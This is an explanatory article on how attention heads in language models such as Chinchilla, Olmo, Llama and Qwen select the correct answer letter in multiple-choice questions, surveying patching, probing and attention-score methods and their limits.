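# Answer-label attention heads: how language models pick the correct letter in multiple-choice questions

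## The task, the parts of the model and the ways of measuring them

Multiple-choice questions are a standard test of language models, the neural networks that predict how a text continues. In the usual format the prompt lists the possible answers, each with a letter beside it, and breaks off where the letter of the right answer should come:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
(A) Venus
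(B) Earth
(C) Mercury
(D) Mars
Answer: (
```

A model that continues with "C" has used some knowledge of astronomy to select Mercury, and has matched Mercury to the letter C. The matching requires no astronomy, but the model can't do it from memory, because the correct letter may change if the planets are listed in a different order. The symbol beside an option is its *answer label*, and the content of the option is its *answer text*. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) points out that the distinction between selecting and matching matters for interpreting test scores, because a wrong letter may come from a misunderstanding of the question, the format, or both.

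The second job has a small research literature within mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's computation in terms of its parts. It began with *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, in which Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) traced how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, does this job. They studied only how the model gets from a known answer text to the letter, not how it retrieves the knowledge. Later groups have looked for the same mechanism in smaller open models, including Olmo (Allen Institute for AI), Llama (Meta) and Qwen (Alibaba).

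### The parts of a transformer

All these models are transformers. A transformer receives its text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Several almost identical tokens can stand for the same letter, so Lieberum and colleagues ended their prompts with an opening bracket to keep the model from spreading its prediction over them. The position of the last token, here the bracket, is the *final position*, from which the model predicts the letter.

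The model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer holds a set of attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Every one of these components takes its input from the current vector at a position and adds its output back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream*. After $L$ layers it is simply a sum:

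$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h} \text{head}_{\ell,h} + \text{mlp}_{\ell}\Big)$$

where $x_0$ is the vector of the token itself. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs contribute to the sum at every position. Because it is a sum, a researcher can take it apart again, and several of the measurements below depend on that.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. At each position it computes three vectors from the residual stream. The *query* encodes what the receiving position is looking for, the *key* encodes what a position offers for matching, and the *value* holds what the head will copy if the two match. The head takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ it can reach, and a function called softmax turns these scores into weights that are positive and sum to one (leaving out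 a constant scale factor):

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

It then adds up the values in these proportions, multiplies the result by an output matrix and writes it into the residual stream at position $i$. Suppose that a head at the final bracket of the Mercury question attends only to the four labels. If the score for C exceeds each of the other three by 4, C receives about 95 per cent of the attention. With a lead of 2 it receives about 71 per cent, and with no lead it receives 25 per cent. A key that points in the right direction but is too short can therefore leave the head's attention spread across the labels.

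Elhage and colleagues divide a head into two parts that can be studied separately. The *QK circuit* (query and key) determines where the head attends, and the *OV circuit* (output and value) determines what it writes when it attends there. For example, a head's QK circuit might direct attention to the correct label, and its OV circuit might copy whatever letter is there. Lieberum and colleagues found heads of roughly this kind in Chinchilla and named them correct-letter heads.

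An MLP, by contrast, transforms the residual stream at one position at a time, so information about the options can reach the final position only through attention heads. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This produces one score per token, called a *logit*, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Experimenters usually take whichever of the four labels has the highest score as the model's answer.

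### What a label can and cannot contain

The sum in the softmax formula runs only over positions up to $i$, so each token has access only to itself and earlier tokens. This rule, called *causal masking*, constrains every theory of how models answer multiple-choice questions. Training cannot put information about an answer text into its own label, because the label comes first. For example, the model's computation at the label C is exactly the same in every layer whether "Mercury" or "Jupiter" follows it.

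A label can still hold information about what precedes it. Label A can reflect only the question. At C, the model may already have ruled out Venus and Earth, and at D, it may already have identified an earlier option as right. Label D is the only one that can indicate that its own option is right, because a model that has rejected the first three options could infer D by elimination.

The *option boundary*, the newline token that ends an option, is much better placed to hold information about that option. The newline after "(C) Mercury" comes after the question, the label and the answer text, so the residual stream there can contain information about all three, along with a judgement on whether Mercury fits. It cannot contain a comparison with Mars, which comes later. The model can compare all four answers only from the end of the last option onwards.

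The letter could reach the final position in at least two ways. In the first, a head early in the model copies the label forward into the tokens of its own option, and a later head at the final bracket attends to the end of the Mercury option and copies the letter from there. Transformers do use steps like these. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that continues repeated sequences. The first copies information from each token into the next, and the second uses that information to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. In the second way, the final position first gets some indication of which option the model has selected, then attends back to the label. The key at C then need only encode which label it is, for instance the third in the list, and the query must specify the third. Causal masking allows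 both routes, so measurements are needed to tell which one a model uses.

### The measuring tools

The simplest measurement uses the sum directly. If the logits come from a sum of outputs, then the contribution of one head or MLP is its own output $f$ multiplied by the unembedding matrix and divided by the same scaling factor $s$ that the model applied to the whole:

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{s}\, W_U f$$

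A component's *direct effect* is what it adds to the logits by itself. One run of the model gives the direct effects of all components. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change any probability, so the direct effect has to be measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects what is being measured. Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the mean effect on A, B, C and D. This picks out components that favour the right letter over the other three, but misses those that raise all four equally and so only make the model more likely to answer with a letter. The direct effect also leaves out everything that happens later in the network, where another component may, for example, cancel a head's increase to the logit of C.

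The *total effect* of a component is the change in the output when an experimenter alters that component and lets every later component respond. A head whose only function is to influence another head has a small direct effect and a large total effect. Neither measure is more correct, since they measure different things, but a large gap between them is often the first sign that a component works through others.

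*Activation patching* is the usual way to measure total effects. It uses two prompts, such as the Mercury prompt and a version in which Mercury and Venus have swapped places, so that the correct letter is A instead of C. After checking that the model answers both correctly, the experimenter runs the second prompt and saves the internal activations. The experimenter then runs the first prompt again, replacing the activation of a single component with the saved one. If the prediction moves from C towards A, the component carries information relevant to the choice. Repeating this for each layer or head shows where the information is. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built their pairs this way in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. Lieberum and colleagues drew their second prompt from the same pool of questions, so both the correct letter and the content differed. They list unintended effects of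 mixing two prompts among the possible reasons for some puzzling results.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. In the planet example, the right answer moves both from C to A and from third place to first, so a successful patch doesn't show whether the component carries the letter "A" or the fact "first option". Separating the two requires another prompt in which letters no longer match positions. Patching will also miss any component that does the same thing in both prompts, such as one that detects that the text is a quiz.

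The direction of a patch also determines what it tests. Patching an activation into a run that lacks some behaviour tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore it. Replacing an activation in a run that shows the behaviour, using one from a run without it, tests whether the original was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a toy circuit. If an output needs both of two components, restoring one has no effect, but removing either damages the output. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but removing one has no effect. Real models contain the second arrangement in the form of backup heads, which take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss, which would make an important head look less than a third as important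 as it is. Lieberum and colleagues scored their patches by how much they restored, and note that this finds a cross-section of the circuit rather than all of its components.

The results also depend on technical choices. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared several metrics and several ways of corrupting the second prompt, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They found that the choice could change which components appeared to matter. They also report tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model into states it does not normally enter. This is less of a concern with a pair of ordinary, well-formed questions than with a prompt containing random noise, though the mixed state in the middle of a patched run may still be unusual.

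*Path patching* narrows the intervention to the connection between two components. Suppose that head $P$ affects the answer, and that a later head $R$ does too. To find out whether $P$ acts through $R$, the experimenter leaves the rest of the network alone and changes only what $R$ receives. If $x$ is the input to $R$, the altered input is

$$x - P(\text{first prompt}) + P(\text{second prompt})$$

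which is possible because $x$ is itself a sum of earlier outputs. The result need not be a change in the predicted letter. One can equally record whether $R$ now attends to a different label, and by patching only the query of $R$ one can learn whether $P$ helps to decide what $R$ looks for. Path patching can thus establish who supplies whom, which ordinary patching leaves open. It inherits the other limits of patching, above all the dependence on the chosen pair of prompts, and the number of possible connections in a large model is enormous.

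*Vocabulary projection*, also known as the logit lens, treats the residual stream at the final position partway through the network as if it were the final vector. The experimenter applies the last normalisation and the unembedding matrix to it and sees which tokens score highest. Repeating this at each layer shows when the letter C overtakes A, B and D, and when it overtakes the rest of the vocabulary. Wiegreffe and colleagues report both logits and probabilities, because logits add up across components and show when a component pushes a letter down, while probabilities show when a layer raises every token equally and so changes nothing. The method involves no intervention, so it cannot show that a representation has any effect. A negative result in an early layer is also weak evidence that the answer is absent, as Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge, since the model may already hold it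 in a form that the unembedding matrix does not pick up. They consider projection and patching complementary, because patching can locate information before it takes the form of a token and projection can follow it afterwards.

A *linear probe* looks for information in whatever form it takes, provided that a weighted sum can extract it. Wong and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream $r$ at each option boundary to predict whether the model would choose that option:

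$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot r + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps the score to the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Wong and colleagues trained the probe on 90 per cent of their questions and tested it on the rest, keeping all the options of a question on the same side of the split. A second kind of probe chose among four classes and read positions after the last option. If such a probe succeeds, the information is present at that position and layer, but the model may not use it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have found a by-product of the computation. One way to check is to combine the probe with patching, by changing the activation only along the direction $w$ and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. If it doesn't, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may spread the relevant information over more than one direction.

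### The test questions

Three public question sets recur in this research. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has roughly 16,000 four-option questions from 57 subjects, many taken from practice material for professional and university exams. Lieberum and colleagues used only six subjects in which Chinchilla did particularly well, because they assumed a mechanism is easier to find where it works. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description, which tests common sense more than academic knowledge. ARC-Easy, the easier part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, contains elementary and middle-school science questions. Wong and colleagues used 2,365 of its four-option questions.

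A wrong letter on questions like these is ambiguous for the reason given at the start, so some researchers have written tasks in which the prompt supplies the answer. Lieberum and colleagues asked which of four options matches a given token, for example "concent", with the options "concent", "confir", "rout" and "cand". Wiegreffe and colleagues made a set called Copying Colors from Context, with items such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and the options yellow, grey, blue and pink. They first asked for the colour without any options, and every model they tested produced the right word every time. If one of those models then gives the wrong letter, the cause must be how it handles the list and its labels, because it cannot be missing knowledge. Some smaller models do make this error.

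The remaining ability is called *symbol binding*, a term from *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022), whose conference version later papers cite as Robinson and Wingate (2023). Common practice at the time was to score each answer text separately as a continuation of the question, which requires no labels. Robinson and colleagues argued for putting all the options into one prompt and asking for a letter, but noted that this helps only if the model can tie letters to texts. They defined this ability by behavior, as choosing the same text whatever the order of the options. To measure it, they presented a question in every possible order, 24 of them for four options, and calculated the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequent answer. A model can score highly even if all its answers are wrong. A low score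 doesn't necessarily mean poor binding, since a model with no preference among the texts may change its answer with the order even if its binding is sound, which is another reason to use questions with a known answer.

In the corn example, the model may already have learned in training that corn is yellow, so Wong and colleagues reworded the items as "This object is white. What color is this object?", which leaves the prompt as the only source of the answer. They also point out that the correct option is still the only one whose text appears in the question, so an internal signal that seems to mark the correct answer may only mark a repeated word. For that reason, they trained their probes on ARC-Easy, where matching words is a much less reliable guide to the answer, and used the colour task as a further test.

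## Which attention heads raise the correct letter at the end

Any attention head or MLP in Chinchilla could add to the logit of the correct letter. Lieberum and colleagues first studied the components that change the logits directly, then examined the inputs to those components. They used the 70-billion-parameter model because the smaller Chinchilla models they tried could not match answers to letters.

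### Measuring the effect on four letters

Lieberum and colleagues calculated direct effects with only four rows of the unembedding matrix, those for A, B, C and D. For a component with output $f(p)$ on prompt $p$, and with the root mean square (RMS) of the final residual stream as the scaling factor, this gives four numbers:

$$\Delta_{ABCD}(p) = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}_p}\, W_U^{ABCD} f(p)$$

The net effect is what remains after subtracting their mean:

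$$\Delta_{\text{net}}(p) = \Delta_{ABCD}(p) - \underset{ABCD}{\text{mean}}\big[\Delta_{ABCD}(p)\big]$$

A component's score on a prompt is its net effect on the correct letter. Suppose C is correct and a head adds 0.2 to the logit of A, 0.1 to B, 1.3 to C and nothing to D. The mean is 0.4, so the head's net effect on C is 0.9, which is its score. Its net effects on A, B and D are −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4.

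The four net effects always sum to zero, so if each letter is right equally often, a constant preference for one letter, however strong, doesn't change a head's average net effect on the correct letter. For example, a head that adds 1 to the logit of B in every question has a net effect on the correct letter of 0.75 when B is right and −0.25 when any other letter is right, which averages to zero.

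While exploring the model, Lieberum and colleagues found several components that raise the logits of all four letters together, but this baseline excludes them. Subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary would have included them, along with components that only lower the logits of other words.

The calculation is still approximate because it holds the RMS fixed, while changing a component would also change the RMS. This effect is small for most components, since the last few layers contribute most of the final RMS.

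### Forty-five components

Lieberum and colleagues averaged each component's net effect over 128 prompts, drawn at random from their six MMLU subjects and given without solved examples. A few components had moderately large effects, and many had small ones. The 45 components with the largest positive effects accounted for 80 per cent of the summed positive effect. They were 32 heads (about 0.6 per cent of the model's heads) and 13 MLPs (about 16 per cent of its MLPs).

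The 80 per cent is a share of the positive effects only. Some components consistently lower the correct letter, and Lieberum and colleagues left these out of the total. If, for example, the positive effects summed to 10 and the negative ones to −4, the 45 components would contribute 8, more than the whole network's net effect of 6. The number 45 also depends on the threshold. Because the tail is so long, a threshold of 90 per cent would have produced a considerably longer list.

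Lieberum and colleagues also tested all 45 components together. They patched the components' outputs from one prompt into a run on a second prompt, and checked whether the model gave the letter that was correct for the first. For comparison, they measured how well the model did on the first prompt without patching, and how well its answers matched the correct letter for an unrelated prompt. With 128 prompts for each correct letter, the patch recovered most of the model's accuracy and most of its loss, the negative log probability of the correct letter.

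This is good evidence that the 45 outputs together carry the choice of letter, but it does not show that the 45 components can make that choice unaided, because their outputs came from a run in which the rest of the network was intact. The set did not depend much on the exam questions. Lieberum and colleagues report largely the same components on the synthetic task in which the model only has to find a given token among the options, though they do not show the data.

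### Four classes of head

To find out what the 32 heads do, Lieberum and colleagues looked at where each one attends from the final position. Attention weights alone can mislead, since a head may put most of its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero and so copy almost nothing from it. They therefore multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector at that position. A weight of 0.9 on a value of length 0.1 then counts for 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of length 5 counts for 0.5. On this measure of value-weighted attention, the heads fall roughly into four classes:

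- Correct-letter heads attend to the label of the correct option. The head with the largest direct effect of all, number 62 in layer 40 (written L40 H62), belongs to this class.
- Single-letter heads attend mostly to one fixed label, whichever answer is right.
- Uniform heads spread their attention about equally over the four labels.
- Amplification heads sit late in the network and attend to the last few tokens of the prompt. Lieberum and colleagues named them on the hypothesis that they strengthen information about the answer that has already arrived there.

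The boundaries between the classes are not sharp, and a few heads fit none of them. Lieberum and colleagues sorted the heads by inspecting their attention patterns, and Nanda, a co-author, describes the search for the circuit in an online summary as many months of manual work. The evidence is strongest for the correct-letter heads, which the study examines in detail, while the function of the amplification heads is a guess based on their depth and attention pattern.

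Nearly all of these heads take their information from the labels or the last few tokens. Only two, L24 H18 and L28 H23, draw much from anywhere else. This is evidence against one of the two routes that causal masking permits, in which the model first copies each label forward into its answer text. If the model did this, the heads that write the letter should attend to the answer text, and they do not. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that Chinchilla has probably selected an answer before these heads act, and that the heads attend to the labels only to find the matching letter.

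Lieberum and colleagues also describe how a head could find the answer and its letter in one step, using only the information a label can contain about earlier options. The head would not attend to any label after the correct answer. Among the remaining labels, it would attend most to the one with the most wrong answers before it. If C is correct, the head would not attend to D. Labels A, B and C have zero, one and two wrong answers before them, so C would receive the most attention. Lieberum and colleagues think L30 H45, one of the heads outside the four classes, may work in a similar way, but their only evidence is its attention pattern.

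### What a single-letter head could contribute

A head that attends to B in every question cannot solve the task alone. The label B comes before the text of its option, so causal masking prevents the label's token from carrying information about whether that option is right. Most heads that attend to a single letter also seem to behave much the same whichever answer is correct. Lieberum and colleagues make an exception for heads that attend to D, because the model could judge D by eliminating the other three options.

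It is a little surprising that the list includes single-letter heads, since a constant preference for one letter averages out to zero when each letter is correct equally often. Either the correct letters were unevenly distributed among the 128 prompts, or these heads respond somewhat to the correct answer, but the effect is hard to see in an averaged attention plot. Nanda describes one head as attending to B if it is correct, which fits the second explanation.

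Small responses of this sort could add up. Suppose there were four heads, one for each letter, and each added 1.0 to its letter's logit when that letter was wrong and 1.3 when it was right. Each head would seem to raise the same letter regardless of the answer, but together they would give the correct letter a lead of 0.3, and five such sets would give it a lead of 1.5. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the single-letter heads may together form a general method through attention head superposition, in which several heads share a function that none of them performs alone. They left testing this to future work.

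The uniform heads are similarly hard to explain. A head that attended to all four labels equally and copied them equally would have a net effect of zero, so the uniform heads on the list must differ from this pattern in some way that the study does not establish.

### Where direct and total effects disagree

Lieberum and colleagues also tested whether later components cancel these direct effects. They patched each of the 45 components separately and measured its total effect, which is the net change in the logit of the letter that was correct in the prompt supplying the activation. If later components did not respond to the patch, this change should on average be at least as large as the direct effect, because the patch also removes an output that may have favoured another letter.

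The direct and total effects agreed only loosely. One head, L24 H18, had a far larger total than direct effect, because it works mainly by influencing the correct-letter heads. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues say they have no satisfying explanation for this, but offer several possibilities. Later parts of the model may calibrate its confidence by weakening logits that have become too high. Mixing activations from two prompts, or holding the RMS fixed in the direct-effect calculation, may also have unintended consequences.

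*Copy Suppression* (2023), a paper on attention heads in the small model GPT-2, reports that some later heads weaken a strong prediction. These "negative heads" attend to a name because earlier heads have already promoted it, and they then lower its logit. If Chinchilla had a head like this, a correct-letter head that added 0.9 to C's logit might trigger a later reduction of 0.4, for a total effect of 0.5. Chinchilla does contain components with consistently negative direct effects, but nobody has shown that they respond to the correct-letter heads.

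In a larger sample of 1,024 prompts, the total effect of each component varied widely from prompt to prompt. L30 H26, for instance, had a median total effect of zero but a substantial effect in some prompts. Surprisingly, almost all 45 components had a negative total effect when B was the correct answer. Inserting a component's output from a question whose answer is B into another question usually made B less likely relative to the other letters.

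Lieberum and colleagues don't know why this happens, but they suspect that backup behaviour is partly responsible. The joint test gives some support for this, since patching all 45 components at once prevents them from compensating for one another, and it restored most of the performance. But backup behaviour doesn't explain why B differs from A, C and D.

Some of the 45 components on the list may contribute little to the final answer, because their contributions can be cancelled. Lieberum and colleagues considered removing components with little total effect, but decided against it because the total effects were so noisy. L40 H62's ranking as the most important correct-letter head is likewise based on its direct effect.

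### The same search in Olmo, Llama and Qwen

Wiegreffe and colleagues ran a similar search in three much smaller models, each the best performer they tested from its family. Olmo 0724 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct each have 32 layers of 32 heads, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B has 28 layers of 12 heads. The prompts came from HellaSwag, MMLU and the colour-copying task, and in the main experiments each question followed three solved examples.

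They began by patching the whole residual stream at the final position, one layer at a time, between two versions of a question with the correct option in different places. In Olmo, patching before layer 24 hardly affected the answer, apart from a small effect at layers 22 and 23 on HellaSwag. From layer 24 onwards, the patched model gave the answer from the other version. This sharp change makes sense if attention brings the decisive information to the final position in layer 24. The attention heads in that layer read the original options and overwrite the effect of an earlier patch. A patch after layer 24 replaces a vector that already contains the information.

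Wiegreffe and colleagues patched the outputs of the attention heads and the MLPs separately, and found that the effect at layer 24 came from attention. They then patched individual heads in the last ten layers, using a subset of HellaSwag, and found that a single head in layer 24 was responsible.

Under vocabulary projection, the largest increases in the correct letter's logit and probability came later, at layers 26 and 29. The attention heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 did the most to separate the correct letter from the other three. Layer 31 raised the logits of all tokens, which left the probabilities unchanged. When Wiegreffe and colleagues projected each head separately, only 1 to 4 of the 32 heads in each layer had more than a negligible effect on any answer letter. Most of the heads that promoted letters also discriminated between them, and some promoted particular letters more than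 others, much like Chinchilla's single-letter heads. The pattern was similar in Qwen.

Projection and patching can give different layers because projection misses information that is not yet in the form of a token. The layer-24 head may write the choice in another form, perhaps as the option's position in the list, which later heads then turn into a letter. Patching still detects this head's effect. Patching a single head in layer 29 has less effect because the other heads continue to promote the original letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues propose that information needs a couple of layers of processing before it shows up as a higher score for a token. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly with path patching from the layer-24 head to the later ones.

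In the Chinchilla study's terms, the layer-24 head in Olmo has a large total effect and a small direct effect, like Chinchilla's L24 H18. The Olmo heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 have the direct effects expected of correct-letter heads. The shared layer number is a coincidence, because layer 24 is less than a third of the way through Chinchilla and three quarters of the way through Olmo. The comparison is incomplete because Wiegreffe and colleagues did not classify the heads by where they attend.

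Within each model, the important layers were largely the same for all three sets of questions. Olmo does much better at copying colours than at MMLU, so this overlap suggests that the heads help choose a letter rather than supply knowledge of the subject. The layers and the size of the logits differed between models, even models of about the same size. Qwen also showed a fairly strong preference for A at layer 20, whatever the correct answer was, but this had mostly disappeared by layer 22. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the preference may arise because the token "A" is common in ordinary text.

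Both studies focus on the final position. Wong and colleagues caution that this may miss a decision the model made at an earlier token. They tested earlier positions by intervening on the residual stream, but left tests of individual heads to future work.

### Later searches for individual heads

More recent studies have also found small sets of influential heads, but they select heads by different criteria, so their results are not straightforward replications. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) scores the heads of LLaMA3.1-8B by how well the query matches the key at a token representing each option, leaving out the model's adjustment for distance between tokens. It calls heads *select-and-copy heads* if they choose an option by its content and copy its label. The score shows how well a head singles out the right option, but it does not measure how much the head adds to the letter's logit.

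*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) extends the search to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. For every head, the study measures how much more attention goes to the most-attended option than to the rest, and averages this margin over many questions. It repeats the measurement with different sets of labels. Four heads rank in the top ten every time, and the study calls them copy heads. Their margins are larger with some labels than with others. The margin alone does not show whether the most-attended option is correct.

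In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough intervention-based search for these heads. They studied questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt includes a passage arguing for a wrong option. They replaced the output of each head and MLP with its output from a run where a neutral sentence took the passage's place, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. In each of four models, one or two heads in the middle layers stood out, which they call decision heads.

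Heads found this way might have been specific to persuasion, so Sun and colleagues ran a second test on BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA). Its questions come in pairs with the same three options. In the first version, the context is too vague to settle the question, so the correct answer is the "unknown" option. The second version adds evidence for one of the other options. For 500 pairs per model, Sun and colleagues replaced one head's output at the final position in the first version with its output from the second. They did this for every head in all four models, which required nearly two million patches. For the strongest head in each model, the table gives the average change in the logit of the supported option relative to the "unknown" option, and the share of questions in which the answer switched to the supported option.

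| Model | Heads tested | Strongest head | Change in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 1,024 | L17 H24 | 4.64 | 44.6% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 768 | L29 H11 | 11.03 | 47.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 | L18 H18 | 4.40 | 61.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,152 | L24 H29 | 11.29 | 6.0% |

In Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the strongest head was one that the persuasion experiment had already identified. In OLMo-2, the head from that experiment, L18 H19, came second. Replacing its output, one of about a thousand, switched 40.4 per cent of the answers. Qwen's head shifted the logits more than any other in the table but rarely changed the answer, because the "unknown" option started with a lead of 22.8 and kept a lead of about 11.5.

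However, from the final position these heads attend mainly to the newline at the end of an option and hardly at all to the labels, so they are not correct-letter heads. Sun and colleagues consider them more like L24 H18 in Chinchilla than L40 H62.

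## How information about the chosen answer reaches the end of the prompt

The heads that attend to the labels in Chinchilla and those that attend to the newlines in smaller models may reflect the two routes that causal masking permits. On the *lookup route*, one head moves information about which option was chosen, such as "third option", to the final position, and a later head uses it to find the label. On the *carry-forward route*, an early head copies the letter to the end of its option, and a head at the final position later copies it from there.

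On both routes, some head attends from the final position to the end of the correct option, so this pattern alone isn't enough to distinguish them. The lookup route also requires a head in a later layer that attends to the correct label, so the head that reads the end of the option should have a small direct effect and a large total effect. On the carry-forward route, the head that reads the end of the option supplies the letter itself, so no head at the final position has to attend to the labels. Some head must still attend from inside each option to its label to bring the letter forward.

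### Content gatherers in Chinchilla

To find out what directs the correct-letter heads to the right label, Lieberum and colleagues used path patching on pairs of unrelated questions. One at a time, they replaced the output of each earlier head and MLP at the final position with its output from the second question, changing only what the correct-letter heads received. They then measured how strongly these heads attended to the label that was correct in the second question. The labels come before the final position, so their keys stayed the same, and any shift in attention had to come from the queries.

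Six heads had the strongest effects. L19 H51, L24 H18 and L26 H20 attend from the final position to the last tokens of the correct answer text. Lieberum and colleagues called such heads *content gatherers*. L24 H18 stood out most. The content gatherers sometimes divide their attention between the ends of different answers, perhaps because the model is uncertain which one is right.

L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56 attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt, much as the amplification heads do. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that they clean up or strengthen a signal that the content gatherers have written to those tokens. Elsewhere they count L28 H23 as a content gatherer, although it is not among the six.

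The answer text alone could not have produced this result, although the name "content gatherers" suggests that these heads move that text. Suppose the first question asks for the capital of France and the second is the one about Mercury. If L24 H18 wrote only "Mercury" at the final position, it would match nothing in a list of cities, and nothing would direct the correct-letter heads to C. No intermediate component could have turned the text into something more useful, because path patching alters only the direct connection. The output of L24 H18 must therefore indicate the option itself, for example by its letter or its place in the list.

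The head presumably gets this indication from the end of the answer text, where it attends. If so, Chinchilla also carries information from the label, or from the order of the list, forward into each option. The two routes would then share their first step and differ in whether the final position attends back to the label.

Lieberum and colleagues did not validate the whole circuit, and their diagram of it uses dashed lines for connections that they hypothesised but did not prove. For example, they believe, but did not prove, that the amplification heads act on the letter after the correct-letter heads have raised it. They also leave open how information about an answer collects at its last token, how the content gatherers' queries form, and whether the keys at the labels come from the same MLPs as the values. They guess that a content gatherer's query is a compressed version of the question,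 which matches whichever answer text resembles it.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) also finds heads that supply the queries of other heads, in a task where the prompt describes several coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. Path patching into the queries of the heads that copy the colour identified a few heads that attend to the object in question and to the word "color". Intervening on these heads reduced accuracy to 35 per cent, close to a random choice among the three colours, while the same intervention on random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9 per cent. The paper also calls these heads content gatherers, but they collect information about the object and property in the question, whereas Chinchilla's content gatherers attend to the end of the chosen answer.

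### Select-and-copy heads and the QK-score

For open models, much of the evidence comes from *Listening to the Wise Few*, which its authors revised in September 2026. For each head and each option $i$, the study calculates a *QK-score*:

$$S_i = q_N \cdot k_{t_i}$$

Here $q_N$ is the head's query at the final position $N$, and $k_{t_i}$ is its key at $t_i$, the newline that ends option $i$. The option with the highest score counts as the head's answer. If a head gives the right answer on most questions, the study treats it as a select-and-copy head.

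The score leaves out one step of the real attention calculation. Llama, Qwen and many other models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates every query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The model then compares them as

$$q_N^{\top} R_{t_i - N}\, k_{t_i}$$

where the rotation $R$ depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Option A always lies farther from the end of the prompt than option D, so the rotation can raise or lower a head's attention to an option for reasons unrelated to its content. Removing it leaves a comparison of content, at a price: the option with the highest QK-score is not always the one to which the head attends most.

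The abstract claims that the special properties of these heads depend critically on removing the rotation, but the differences in accuracy are smaller than that suggests. In Llama 3.1 8B without solved examples, accuracy on MMLU was 62.7 per cent with ordinary attention and 63.4 per cent with the QK-score. The largest gap across the four question sets was 3.9 points, on HellaSwag. Sun and colleagues likewise report that the heads they studied attend to much the same places without the rotation.

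Finding the best head this way requires questions with known answers. For cases where none are available, the study proposes a *HeadScore*, which needs only the questions:

$$\text{HeadScore} = \Big(\text{mean}\sum_{i} a_{N,t_i}\Big) \times \Pr\big(\text{top option} \ne \text{usual option}\big)$$

The score is the product of two factors. The first is the average share of attention that goes from the final position to the option boundaries. The second is the share of questions in which the head attends most to an option other than its usual one. A head that puts 80 per cent of its attention on the boundaries and attends most to its usual option in 30 per cent of questions scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A head that attends most to the last option in every question scores zero.

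The formula doesn't distinguish right choices from wrong ones, so a head that always attended to the longest option could also score 0.56. The highest-scoring head was also one of the consistently accurate heads in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but the study found other high-scoring heads that performed badly. The abstract's claim that HeadScore recovers the best heads in every tested model goes well beyond these results.

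### How accurate a single head can be

The study covered 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It used 10,000 questions from each of four datasets: MMLU, HellaSwag, CosmosQA (questions about a short passage) and HaluDialogue (questions asking for the most suitable reply in a conversation). For each model and dataset, it used 5 per cent of the questions to find the head with the most accurate QK-scores, then tested that head on the rest.

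Every question had two extra options, "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct. They help identify heads that reach 25 per cent accuracy without using the content of the options. A head that always picks the last option is right a quarter of the time with four options and never with six. The accuracy of a head that picks at random falls from 25 to about 17 per cent. Heads that did well with four options usually did about as well with six.

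The best heads outperformed the models' own answers by the widest margins when the prompt contained no solved examples. On HellaSwag, Llama 3 8B answered 33.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while its best head reached 60.9 per cent. On HaluDialogue, Llama 3.1 70B scored 18.9 per cent and its best head 68.7 per cent. The study concludes that models often contain the right answer in their middle layers but fail to output it.

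Much of the 49.8-point difference comes from the model's own low score. Guessing among the four real options would have scored 25 per cent. The instruction-tuned version of the same model, which was further trained to follow requests, scored 62.9 per cent on its own and 78.8 per cent through its best head. Llama 3 70B gained nothing from its best head on either MMLU or HellaSwag.

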